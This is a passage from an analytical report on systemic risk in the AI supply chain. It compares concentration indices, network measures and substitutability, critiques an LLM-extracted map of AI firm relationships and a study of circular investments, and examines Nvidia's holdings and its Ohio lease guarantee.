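| Chips are interchangeable | 33% of developer output lost | 33% lost |
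| Every input is essential | 33% lost | 100% lost |

A designer's reach triples between the two versions, but under the first assumption the loss doesn't change. The crossed version may even be safer in that case, since a developer might survive losing a third of its computing power but not all of it. Someone with a complete and accurate map of the links still couldn't tell which version was riskier without knowing how easily one designer's supply could substitute for another's.

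For an intermediate case, suppose a quarter of the work in the crossed version needs chips from all three designers and the rest can run on any chip. If one designer fails, the loss is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%. Spare capacity can reduce the loss. If all chips are interchangeable and the two surviving designers can each make 20% more, the loss falls from 33% to 20%, and if they can make 50% more, it disappears. In the parallel version, the cloud that lost its supplier would have to sign up with a new one to use this spare capacity, so the size of the loss would depend on a link that didn't exist before the failure.

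### One manufacturer behind all three designers

If we add a single manufacturer that makes the chips for all three designers, its failure stops all output in both versions and under both assumptions, because there is no other manufacturer.

| Measure after adding the manufacturer | Parallel | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Index for designers, clouds and developers | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Index for manufacturing | 1 | 1 |
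| Interface share, manufacturing as its own layer | 100% | 100% |
| Interface share, manufacturing and design as one layer | 67% | 86% |
| Manufacturer's reach in two steps | 6 | 6 |
| A designer's reach in two steps | 2 | 6 |
| Manufacturer's reach in three steps | 9 | 9 |

The indices for the three original layers don't change. But once manufacturing counts as a layer, its index is 1, so the sector view is enough to reveal a bottleneck this simple. It shows the risk as clearly as any network measure could, using a single market share.

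It does require finely drawn layers. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) sorts 1,246 AI firms into five layers and puts chip designers and chip manufacturers in the same layer. If an analyst did that here and all four firms had equal sales, the index would fall from 0.33 to 0.25, so adding a firm on which everyone depends would make the layer look less concentrated. The index would rise above 0.33 only if the manufacturer took more than half of the combined sales. Combining the layers also lowers the interface share, even though the supply chain is unchanged, because the manufacturer's links now count as links within a layer.

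Reach ignores layers, so it works under either classification, but the result depends on how many steps are counted. The US study counted firms within two steps. In the crossed version, this gives the manufacturer a reach of six, the same as each designer. The count needs a third step to show that the manufacturer can stop everyone. A supply chain with more stages needs more steps. From ASML, for example, it takes four steps to get to a developer.

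A map of links becomes more useful when a layer has several firms but the AI industry uses only one of them. Suppose two manufacturers each have half the market, and all three designers use the same one. The manufacturing index is 0.5, but the manufacturer they use has a reach of nine and the other has a reach of zero. TSMC is a milder case, with 72.5% of all contract manufacturing and 99% of accelerators. An analyst can correct the index by narrowing the market to AI chips, but doing this correctly requires knowing who buys what, which is information about links. The Atradius economist in GTR similarly advises traders and lenders to map their exposure across several tiers of the supply chain, not just to direct trading partners.

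### How replaceable AI inputs are

The two assumptions about the failed designer correspond to two kinds of supply relationship that look the same on a map of links. A cloud that buys accelerators from three designers may have three versions of one input. An accelerator designer needs processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and Epoch AI treats all three as necessary. Both buyers have three incoming links, but the cloud may be safer for having three, while losing any one input can stop the accelerator designer's production.

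An input's share of spending doesn't show whether it is essential. Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up 15% of the leading designers' spending on components at the end of 2025, and memory 63%. A model that scaled each loss by spending would predict that losing all packaging would cut output by 15%, but no accelerator can be finished without it. Car makers faced a similar problem in late 2025, when an ownership dispute at the chip maker Nexperia stopped its exports from China. According to the economist in GTR, this brought European car plants to within weeks of a standstill, although he describes the chips as a relatively straightforward product.

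Whether accelerators from different designers can replace one another depends heavily on software. The OECD describes CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as in essence the industry standard, so a developer that leaves Nvidia has to adapt its programs as well as buy other chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI predominantly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that it would spread its work across Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's processors (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025, *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*). A failure at Nvidia would therefore hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, at least at first.

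Epoch AI states that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the biggest cloud companies for computing power. The cloud market's index of 0.14 does not reflect this dependence, because most of the smaller providers it includes are not a realistic alternative for training a frontier model.

Substitution between suppliers is rarely observable, but memory buyers can evidently move a large part of their orders within months. Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter as it shipped more of its newest products to big technology companies. Samsung then overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to a Bernstein estimate reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The estimate is based on Korean export statistics, so it may be off.

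They cannot do it within days, however. The shift happened partly because SK hynix's new memory had technical trouble and customers took longer to certify it, which delayed full production until the third quarter. Every supplier has to pass this kind of certification before a chip designer will use its product. Samsung gained share so quickly because it had already started mass shipments in February. If SK hynix had stopped without warning, buyers would have needed Samsung or Micron to have both a certified product and spare capacity, and the market shares don't show whether either did. The concentration index fell by only 0.03 over the quarter in which the shift began.

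Pirrone and colleagues have tried to build substitutability into a single score for the whole industry. They rate five inputs to frontier models (computing, data, talent, capital and energy) from 0 for secure to 1 for completely vulnerable, and combine the ratings as

V = 1 − Π (1 − V_i)^(α_i),

where V_i is the rating of input i and α_i is its weight. Because the formula multiplies, abundant data cannot make up for a lack of power, and if any one input is rated 1 the whole score is 1. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's theory of production, named after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

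The score is 0.82 when the inputs are weighted by judgements of how replaceable and how critical each one is, and 0.55 when they are weighted equally. Recalculating from the paper's published ratings gives 0.81 and 0.59, but the gap is large either way and comes entirely from those judgements. A language model suggested the judgement-based weights, and the researchers call them preliminary. They also find that leaving out the two least reliable measurements raises the score to its maximum of 1, because energy is then rated 1. They take this as support for their conclusion, but it could equally be a reason to distrust a formula in which a single capped rating overrides everything else.

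Their reasoning about what cannot be replaced is more useful than the score. A new advanced factory costs over $20 billion and takes three to five years to build, and a chip designed for TSMC's process cannot simply move to Samsung's, because the two companies manufacture differently. This suggests that estimates of substitutability should specify a time period. Almost no advanced input is replaceable within one month, some memory is within one year, and even a factory might be within five years.

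### Possible repairs

The following adaptations are proposals, and they still need testing on real AI firms.

The interface share can be calculated separately for supply and financing links. It fails for supply links because they have to cross layers, so the share cannot vary. A cloud company can invest in a developer or in another cloud company, so the share of financing links that cross layers can vary, and it already differs between countries. Rishabh and Shreeti find that most investment deals by AI firms go to companies in the investor's own layer in every economy they study except the United States, India and Japan.

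The interface share should be calculated separately for supply links and investments. Suppose the nine firms in the crossed version have four investments, two within a layer and two between layers, and then make four more, all between layers. The interface share for financing rises from 50% to 75%. If the 18 supply links, which all run between layers, are included, the share rises only from 20/22 (91%) to 24/26 (92%), a change that is easy to miss.

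The data for this measure can be bought. Rishabh and Shreeti took their firms from PitchBook, a commercial database, sorted them with a language model and checked the results by hand. They have published their dataset, so a supervisor could reuse the classification, but keeping a list of deals up to date would require a subscription or a reporting rule. Counting deals also gives a $10 million stake the same weight as a $10 billion one. Frost and colleagues found that the biggest listed US technology firms took part in nearly 70% of all recent deals in AI models, and most of these firms also train models themselves. Whether such a deal crosses layers depends on which of the investor's businesses counts as its main one, so the share of deals that cross layers should be reported as a range.

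**Comparison with an expected pattern.** Random mixing, a baseline used for the US financial network, makes little sense for a supply chain. Among three layers of three firms, it gives an expected interface share of 75% because it allows developers to sell chips to designers. A better baseline would include only links that could exist. In the example, these are the 9 from designers to clouds and the 9 from clouds to developers. The parallel version has 33% of these links and the crossed version has all of them, so this density distinguishes the two versions, which the interface share could not do.

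The same baseline can be used for reach. If each of the 18 possible links exists with a probability of one-third, a designer reaches on average 1 cloud and 3 × (1 − (8/9)³) = 0.9 developers, or 1.9 firms in total. The parallel version's reach of two is therefore about what chance would produce with so few links. If one designer supplied all three clouds and each cloud supplied a different developer, that designer would reach six firms with the same number of links, well above the chance average.

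This comparison needs more data than the financing share does, because the analyst must know which links are absent. In a list of press announcements, an unannounced contract looks the same as one that doesn't exist. For the first half of the chain, Epoch AI's data on chip owners are a reasonable substitute. They estimate which companies held chips from five designers from 2022 to 2025. For the second half, from clouds to developers, an analyst would depend on voluntary disclosure by the companies or on a regulator with the power to request the data.

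**Links across communities.** A supervisor could replace the official layers with communities found by an algorithm, as researchers have done for real AI organisations using public documents. In the parallel version, the algorithm would find the three chains, with a modularity of 0.67 and no links between them. If one designer then began to supply a second cloud, one of the seven links (14%) would cross a community boundary. This measure would therefore detect the start of the change from separate chains to a shared network, which the interface share does not show.

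The share of links that cross communities is also unreliable at the other extreme, the fully crossed version. No division into groups there has a modularity above zero, so the best answer is arguably a single community of nine. No links would then cross communities, giving the same 0% as three isolated chains. A different run of the algorithm might stop at three groups, also with a modularity of zero, and then 12 of the 18 links (67%) would cross. The share is meaningful only alongside the number of communities and the modularity.

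The main attraction of this proposal is that it doesn't require classifying firms, many of which work in several layers. It still requires the list of links, and missing links are a particular problem because a few unreported contracts between two groups can make one community look like two.

**A replacement time for every link.** None of the three repairs above supplies the missing quantity, which is an estimate for each link of how much output the buyer would lose if the supplier stopped, for example after a month and after a year. The crossed version would require 36 such numbers for its 18 links. Public sources can support a rough version. Pirrone and colleagues needed 66 sources and about 40 hours of work to produce 15 figures, but these describe the industry as a whole, not any one buyer. Buyers hold better information, such as their stocks of spare parts, certified second suppliers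 and notice periods, but they have commercial reasons not to share it.

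## A network of AI organisations built from public documents

Most of these repairs need a list of links between AI firms. Cen and colleagues built the closest thing to a public list by extracting relationships from news articles, press releases and company blogs dated from November 2022 to October 2026. Their network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Anyone can download the data, and every extracted relationship includes the URL of its source.

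Earlier maps mostly sorted firms into categories without showing who supplies whom. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025), a talk given while the team was building the dataset, begins with one example, a chart of "big data" companies that Matt Turck first drew in 2012 and updated almost every year. By 2024 it had too many names to be legible. The investment firm Menlo Ventures and the research company CB Insights have published similar charts. The sorting of 1,246 AI firms by Rishabh and Shreeti also leaves out supply links.

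Other researchers mapped links between pieces of software rather than organisations. In 2023 Bommasani and co-authors connected models to the datasets behind them, and Laufer and co-authors later analysed dependencies among two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), a paper separate from the talk, treated supply chains as directed graphs but covered only models and datasets, leaving computing power for later. The 2026 dataset adds dated links between organisations at every layer, including investments as well as sales.

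### From web pages to links

The search starts from 36 organisations that provide AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Nvidia. For each organisation and each month, software runs eight Google searches that combine the organisation's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". Two searches cover the whole web and return up to 15 results each. The other six cover only TechCrunch, VentureBeat or Yahoo Finance and return up to five each. If every search returns its maximum, at least half of the results come from these three news sites. The three sites supplied about 45% of the extracted relationships.

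The searches produced over 13,000 usable documents. A language model reads each one twice and lists the pairs of organisations that the text connects. For each pair, it writes a one-sentence description and copies the supporting passage. It also labels the type of relationship (such as investment, supply or partnership), its direction, and whether it is established, proposed or ended.

Cen and colleagues then removed individual people, public statements, rivalries and relationships labelled as ended, which left 15,406 names. They merged variants, for example counting DeepMind and Alphabet as Google, which reduced the total to about 9,700. Dropping organisations that appeared in fewer than three extracted relationships left 4,520.

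A link in the final network is one pair of organisations with one type of relationship, in one direction, in one month. The month comes from the document, so an old investment counts again whenever a journalist mentions it in a new month. The documents report an investment between Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months, a partnership in 47 and supply in 39, so that pair accounts for at least 134 of the 37,472 links.

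### The organisations with the most links

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. For this ranking, Cen and colleagues appear to have counted each partner once in each direction, regardless of how many months the relationship appears in. The table gives seven of their top 15. "All main types" covers supply, investment, ownership, partnership and several other relationships.

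| Organisation | Links, all main types | Reach in two steps | Links, supply only | Reach in two steps, supply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 1,773 | 426 | 1,019 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 1,817 | 275 | 1,017 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 1,737 | 331 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 1,569 | 311 | 852 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 1,598 | 236 | 924 |
| Amazon | 522 | 1,660 | 198 | 1,018 |
| Mistral AI | 351 | 1,477 | 124 | 896 |

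Reach differs little among these firms. Amazon has less than half as many supply links as Google, but its reach is only one organisation smaller. The largest firms supply one another, so any firm that supplies one of them also reaches all of that large firm's customers in the second step. Reach differed between the two versions of the nine-firm supply chain, but in a real network with a few large hubs it is nearly the same for every firm near the centre.

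The reach figures for all types have another problem, which is that their arrows don't all run the same way along the supply chain. The arrow for a sale runs from the supplier to the customer, but when one firm builds on another's product without a reported sale, the arrow runs from the user to the provider. A two-step route can therefore go forwards along the supply chain and then backwards. The supply-only figures don't have this problem.

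The researchers acknowledge that coverage is densest around the large model providers, but all 15 of the most-linked organisations are among the 36 names they searched for, so the ranking mostly reflects the choice of search terms. A firm outside the list appears only if a document about one of the 36 mentions it.

TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators, but it was not a search term and is not in the top 15. It has 52 links tagged as semiconductors, while Nvidia, which was a search term, has 238. AMD and Intel were not search terms either, and they have 69 and 55 such links. The choice of search terms therefore probably explains much of the gap between TSMC and Nvidia.

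But counting links would rank TSMC too low even on a complete map. In the crossed version of the nine-firm supply chain, with one manufacturer behind all three designers, the manufacturer has three links, each designer has four and each cloud has six. The manufacturer is tied for the fewest links, although it can stop every other firm. A link count shows how many relationships the documents report, which depends on how many partners a firm has and how much people write about them. It doesn't measure how much those partners would lose without the firm.

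Governments also pay most attention to familiar end products, such as language models. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compared 117 policy documents with a framework of 14 layers and 137 elements, and found that the policies miss materials, packaging and networking hardware. A map made from public documents is likely to have the least information about the same parts of the chain.

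### Upstream position

To find out who is upstream of whom, Cen and colleagues used SpringRank, a method that De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, had tested on animal behaviour, university hiring and sports results. It treats each link as a spring that tries to hold the supplier exactly one unit above the customer. The scores are the positions that put the least strain on the springs. If s_i is the score of organisation i and A_ij is the number of links from i to j, the method minimises

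H = ½ Σ A_ij (s_i − s_j − 1)².

If A supplies B and B supplies C, no spring is under strain when the scores are 1, 0 and −1. If A also supplies C directly, the extra spring pulls A and C closer together, and the best scores are 0.67, 0 and −0.67. If C supplies A instead, the three form a loop and all score zero, so none is upstream of the others. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the strain unchanged.

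Cen and colleagues applied this to supply links, counting repeated months, and listed only organisations with at least 50 links.

| Most upstream | Score | Most downstream | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 1.60 | United States | −0.79 |
| Groq | 1.41 | India | −0.74 |
| Crusoe | 1.25 | US federal agencies | −0.70 |
| GMI Cloud | 1.19 | US military | −0.67 |
| IREN | 1.16 | Uber | −0.65 |
| Broadcom | 1.14 | Salesforce | −0.28 |

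SpringRank's order is plausible, with chip and computing suppliers at the top and governments and other buyers at the bottom. It also puts TSMC first, which the link count does not. The top and bottom are only 2.4 units apart, although a chip passes from manufacturer to designer to cloud provider to developer before an agency uses the model. Shortcuts and loops in the network compress the scale, as in the example.

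SpringRank measures a firm's place in the supply chain, but a high score doesn't mean that others depend on the firm. A supplier with a single customer always scores exactly one unit above that customer, so a firm whose only business was selling office chairs to TSMC would score 2.60 if the researchers had not required a minimum number of links. GMI Cloud, a small provider of computing power, scores above Broadcom. A supervisor would still need to know whether a firm is replaceable.

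The search list probably affects these scores too. None of the 12 organisations in the table was a search term. Documents about OpenAI or Microsoft will mention what Crusoe sells to them but seldom what Crusoe buys from others, and missing purchases raise Crusoe's score. The documents also show what Uber buys from AI companies but not what it sells, which lowers its score. Organisations outside the search list would therefore tend to score towards either end of the scale even if their true positions were in the middle.

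Cen and colleagues say that names can be added to the search just by changing its settings. Repeating the search with TSMC, ASML and SK hynix on the list would show how far the rankings depend on which companies it starts from. When the researchers kept only supply links that involve models, Together AI, Amazon and Nvidia ranked highest, ahead of Anthropic.

### Concentration of links

Cen and colleagues also calculated a concentration index, using shares of links instead of shares of sales. They included only established links between companies and again counted repeated months.

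| Part of the network | Companies | Concentration index | Links held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 0.020 | 80% |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.012 | 73% |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.025 | 79% |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 86% |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 71% |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 85% |

Computing and hardware are the most concentrated by this index, which agrees with the market shares. But an index of 0.054 is not on the same scale as the 0.81 or more for accelerator design, because it counts both ends of every link. If one monopolist made one sale to each of 100 buyers, it would hold half of the link ends and each buyer would hold 0.5%. The index would be 0.5² + 100 × 0.005² ≈ 0.25, whereas an index based on sales would be 1. Cen and colleagues warn that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

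They also take the figure for models as a sign of good coverage. About 28 companies with equal shares would produce the same index, 0.036, and they argue that a number above 36, the count of names they started with, would have suggested gaps. This is weak evidence, because a search for 36 names will find most of its links around those names whether or not it misses the rest of the industry.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising over time, but their three measures do not all show this. The share of links held by the top 10% and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell during 2023 and then rose. The third measure, one divided by the concentration index, also rose, so the index itself fell.

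Both trends can occur together when many small firms enter. Suppose ten firms have 100 link ends in total, with two firms holding 30 each and the rest holding 5 each. Later there are 40 firms with 200 link ends, with four firms holding 41 each and the rest holding one each. The share of the top 10% rises from 30% to 82%, partly because the top 10% now means four firms instead of one. The concentration index falls from 0.20 to 0.17 because no firm is as dominant as before. On these data, it would be safer to say that the gap is widening between a growing group of large firms and a growing number of small ones. Even that could partly reflect changes in what journalists cover.

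### Communities and the interface share

Cen and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm, also used for the US financial network, to look for communities. The groups it found cut across the layers of the supply chain. One contains the model developer OpenAI, the cloud companies Microsoft and Oracle, the chip designer AMD and the investor SoftBank. Anthropic is in a group with Amazon, Salesforce and US federal agencies. Nvidia is with Intel, Cisco and Dell, and Google is with Apple and Perplexity.

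If trouble at one firm mainly affects those it deals with most, a supervisor who monitored developers and cloud providers separately would divide these groups. The financial study made the same argument about banks and insurers. However, the communities also contain links unrelated to supply or money. The group with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei includes the United States, probably because the network counts regulation as a relationship and the US government restricts chip sales to China.

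About 55% of links join organisations in different communities. This resembles an interface share, but it is not directly comparable with the share of about 80% in US finance, because the boundaries are of different kinds. Industry codes defined the financial sectors, while the Louvain algorithm puts boundaries where few links cross. If links formed at random among these organisations, about 92% would cross, judging by the sizes of the communities. More than half cross even with boundaries chosen to limit crossings, which suggests that the communities are closely tied to one another.

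The modularity of 0.416 suggests more separation than the 45% of links that fall inside communities. If both figures were right, only 3% of links would be expected to fall inside communities by chance, which is far too low for a network in which ten communities hold 85% of the organisations. The two figures probably rest on different counts, one including repeated months and the other not. A supervisor would have to settle this before tracking either figure over time.

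Cen and colleagues don't report an interface share between layers, and the dataset doesn't provide one directly because it assigns layers to links, not organisations. An analyst could give each firm the layer that appears most often on its sales, but would still have to choose a layer for Google. An interface share would be most useful for investments, but many investors are venture capital funds that belong to no layer.

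To find chokepoints, the researchers counted each organisation's partners in other communities. Google has 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and Nvidia 443. This is nearly the same list as before, since organisations with many partners tend to have many in other communities. The researchers argue that the network is sensitive to the failure of these firms. For computing and hardware alone, Nvidia leads with 165, followed by AMD with 48. TSMC, which manufactures AMD's chips, is eighth with 27.

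### Loops and conflicting accounts

The dataset is more convincing as a tool for finding particular relationships than as a basis for totals. In one of the loops that Cen and colleagues describe, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The reports span more than two years, and being a founding partner need not involve any money, so the reports don't show that the same money moved through the whole loop.

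Another example relevant to bank supervisors is the French bank BNP Paribas, which helped to finance an $830 million loan for a data centre of the developer Mistral. The bank also invested in Mistral's shares and has a multi-year agreement to use its models. If Mistral failed, the bank could lose money on both the loan and the shares, and could also lose a supplier. Records of bank loans would show only the bank's exposure as a lender.

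The researchers found such cases by searching the dataset and did not count every loop, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common loops are. Lists of deals that include amounts are a better basis for counting circular relationships.

The amounts in news reports are often unreliable. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI appears in 31 documents from February 2026 alone. Ars Technica described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive called "never a commitment", and on the same day Yahoo Finance reported that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. In the network, both reports support a single link with no amount attached. A contagion model would need an amount, and one taken from these reports could be wrong by a factor of five.

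The label "established" can also mislead. One link in the dataset records that Amazon "has agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic", but according to the same article Amazon was initially investing $1.25 billion, with an option to add the rest.

Relationships also change while their labels stay the same. In April 2026, 35 documents described a partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. One emphasised Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion, another called the partnership "transactional, not exclusive", and a third described it as "visibly fraying at the seams". OpenAI's deal to use posts from the discussion site Reddit began in May 2024 as a strategic partnership. By September 2026 the press was treating it as a contract worth about $70 million that would soon run out. The network omits the expiry date given in the documents, which a supervisor would want to know.

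Cen noted in the talk that companies describe the same relationship differently in press releases and in filings to the US securities regulator, and that confidentiality clauses hide much of the remaining information. The plan at the time was to use those filings. The 2026 pipeline relies on web searches instead, which gives more weight to press coverage.

### How accurate and complete the links are

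Cen and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. In 45 cases, the article title, both names, the type and the status were all correct. One had the wrong status, and the reviewers could not check the other four because the page had disappeared, had changed or was in Russian. One error in 46 is a good result, but because the sample is small, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%.

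The check didn't cover the direction of the links, which SpringRank and reach depend on, or the relationships that the language model missed. It also didn't test whether a correctly extracted link matters. One of the paper's examples of a data relationship runs from Meta to TechCrunch, because Meta answered a reporter's questions about how it trains its models. Another runs from Google to the developer Inflection AI, because people can log in to Inflection with a Google account. A count of partners gives each of these links the same weight as TSMC's sales to Nvidia.

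About 80% of links appear in only one document in the month concerned, 12% in two and 8% in three or more. A single report can still be true, and most real contracts probably appear in one document at most. Requiring two documents would remove the 80% with only one and leave mainly the most famous firms. Grading the sources may work better. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (2026) extracts links for 130,685 Chinese firms from the short summaries in search results and labels each link with the credibility of its source website, so that users can see how much of the network remains under stricter standards.

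A study of chip makers gives a better idea of how much such networks miss. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) began with 21,245 semiconductor companies and extracted links from the companies' own archived web pages, because news reports and similar sources favour well-known firms. Judged against human readers, the language model found 70% of the pages that described a relationship, and 88% of the pages it picked out did describe one. It was an older model than the one Cen and colleagues used, so it may have missed more than theirs did.

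Many more links never appear on a web page. Köse and colleagues compared their supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the firms in both sources, the web pages gave 1,692 links and the database gave 3,031, but only 380 links appeared in both. If the two sources had found links independently, this overlap would imply a total of about 13,500 (1,692 × 3,031 / 380), of which the two sources together would contain about a third. This is a rough estimate. Prominent relationships are probably more likely to appear in both sources, which would make the true total higher, while false links in either source would make it lower.

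A technical fault can also leave an important firm out of the data, as happened with TSMC in the web archive. Because TSMC is so central to the industry, Köse and colleagues added it separately, using its own press releases and news pages. The share of shortest routes between other firms that pass through TSMC has grown since 2020, and the share that pass through Nvidia has grown since 2022. TSMC's importance is therefore much easier to see in a search that starts with chip companies than in one that starts with model providers, although adding TSMC separately makes this comparison less reliable.

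The chip shortage of 2021–2022 provides a rare test of network measures against a real event. During the shortage, the number of links in Köse and colleagues' network fell, and in most regions so did the usual measures of how central firms are, although one would expect bottlenecks to stand out more when supplies are short. A supervisor relying on those measures would have seen bottlenecks appear to ease. Köse and colleagues don't know why this happened, but suggest that firms may have formed or reported relationships differently.

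## Investments, guarantees and purchase commitments between AI firms

News articles often report a link between two AI companies without giving a reliable amount. Commercial databases of investment deals give more reliable amounts, and company filings are better still for the few firms that have to publish them. Economists at the BIS have used the databases to count how often AI firms invest in companies they also trade with. The filings show how much the largest of these ties could cost.

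### How common circular relationships are

Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, call an investment relationship between two AI firms circular if one of them also supplied the other at any time from 2021 to 2025. They began with the 1,246 firms that Rishabh and Shreeti had sorted into five layers. They took equity and debt deals from PitchBook and supplier-customer ties from FactSet, another commercial database, then searched by hand for anything missing. They found 972 investment relationships between AI firms.

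Circular relationships take three forms. In the most common, which accounts for 64% of them, the investor supplies the firm it invests in. In the second, a customer invests in its supplier, so money flows to the supplier and goods flow back. In the third, the two firms sell to each other, as when a cloud company invests in a developer, rents computers to it and uses its models.

| Measure, 2021–2025 | Share |
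|---|---|
| Investment in AI firms that came from other AI firms, by value | 55.2% |
| Investment by AI firms that went to other AI firms, by value | 28.7% |
| AI-to-AI deals that were circular, by number | 16.1% |
| AI-to-AI deals that were circular, by value | 46.4% |

Circular deals made up 16.1% of deals but 46.4% of the value, so the average circular deal was about 4.5 times the size of the average non-circular one. Circular deals accounted for about 26% of all investment in AI firms (55.2% × 46.4%).

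These percentages should be read with care because the databases do not show how much each investor put into a shared deal. Frost and colleagues count a deal's full value if any of its investors is an AI firm, and treat that full value as circular if any of those AI firms trades with the target. Suppose a developer raises 40, of which 2 comes from its chip supplier and 38 from pension funds. A second developer raises 10, all from an AI firm it doesn't trade with. By this method, circular deals make up 80% of the total (40 of 50). But AI firms invested only 12, of which 2 (17%) came from a firm that also trades with the target.

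The 55.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of disclosed investment that AI firms provided. The 46.4% circular share could be too high or too low. It would be too low if AI suppliers had financed the circular deals alone while outsiders provided most of the money in the other deals.

The definition is also broad. Journalists usually call a deal circular when a single agreement contains both the investment and the purchase. The BIS definition would also include an investment made in 2021 followed by a small, unrelated order in 2025. A company that sells to most of the industry will have a commercial tie to most of the AI firms it invests in, whatever its reasons for investing, so a circular relationship is not evidence that a supplier invested to win sales. However, any supply contract missing from both FactSet and the manual search makes the measured share too low. The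 data also end in 2025, before some of the largest deals.

### Why suppliers finance their customers

Suppliers have long given their customers credit, often for good reasons. A supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer's business is growing. A bank cannot easily see this, so the supplier may finance a young company that a bank would turn away. Customers can also finance their suppliers to secure scarce inputs.

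Nvidia says in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that frontier developers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support. They may have plenty of customers and still be unable to finance a data centre on a 20-year lease. Nvidia compares its support for such leases to the way it secures chips and memory from its own suppliers.

Another, less reassuring reason for a supplier to lend to its customers is that high profit margins let it absorb many defaults. Nvidia's cost of revenue is about a quarter of its sales. If it lent a customer the full price of a $10 chip that cost $2.50 to supply, it would break even if only a quarter of such loans were repaid, whereas a bank could not sustain that many defaults. The incentive to lend is weak while chips are scarce, because another buyer would pay cash for the same chip. It becomes strong when demand slows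 and the chip would otherwise go unsold, which is also when customers are most likely to default.

The telecoms boom of about 2000 is the usual precedent. Francis recounts in *Is there an AI bubble?*, a regularly updated map of AI deals, that Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lent customers money to buy their equipment, booked the sales as revenue and later wrote off the loans. The revenue looked like evidence of demand, though part of it was the manufacturers' own money coming back.

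Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on how much of its revenue could have come from its own investments in other companies. In the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $177.8 billion of revenue and $42.4 billion spent on shares in other companies. If all the money spent on shares had come back as orders, it would have paid for 24% of sales, up from 1.4% in the same months of 2025. Most of Nvidia's revenue therefore still comes from money it did not provide.

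Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in September that the arrangement is not circular because far more money comes back than Nvidia puts in. This is a fair answer to the charge that Nvidia buys its own revenue, but a weaker one on systemic risk, because the more sales depend on a small investment, the more Nvidia has to lose if the customer fails. A stake from Nvidia may also help a developer raise money from others, some of which will pay for chips.

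### Nvidia's holdings and the Ohio guarantee

At the end of July, Nvidia held $42.8 billion of publicly traded shares and $51.2 billion of securities that are not publicly traded. The total of $93.9 billion was up from $35.1 billion in January. Nearly all of the increase came from purchases of $42.4 billion and net gains of $23.7 billion, less $7.2 billion from sales.

The gains made up 17% of Nvidia's profit before tax in those six months. A fall in the value of AI companies would turn them into losses even if every customer kept paying its bills. Nvidia started the half-year with $8.5 billion of debt and borrowed another $24.9 billion during it, though it spent almost as much on buying back its own shares as on buying shares in other companies.

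Francis puts Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $99 billion. The two balance-sheet lines above total about $5 billion less, and they do not separate customers from other companies. Maps of AI deals also leave out ordinary trade credit. In July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion for goods they had already received, up from $38.5 billion in January.

Nvidia's largest single promise is newer than those accounts. On 17 August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease a data centre campus in Ohio (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). The landlord is SB Energy, which SoftBank owns. Earlier press reports had put the guarantee under discussion at about $250 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

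The conditions that would trigger a payment are less clear than the amount. Universal Asset Owners (2026) quotes Nvidia's filing of that day, which describes "multiple residual value guaranties". In a residual value guarantee, the guarantor promises an owner that a property will be worth at least an agreed sum. If the agreed sum is 10 and the property is worth only 6, the guarantor pays 4. On that basis, Dina (2026) concludes in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent.

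Nvidia's own explanation is broader, covering support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a commitment on residual value. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, the quarterly report refers to data centre, power and transmission costs, all under the $105 billion cap. A supervisor should therefore not assume that Nvidia would owe nothing if OpenAI stopped paying.

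Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's lease takes effect in stages as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia expects its exposure to shrink as OpenAI pays the lease. If OpenAI failed in 2027, Nvidia might owe little or nothing under the guarantee. The exposure should be greatest around 2030, so a model that entered $105 billion for 2026 would show the risk several years too early.

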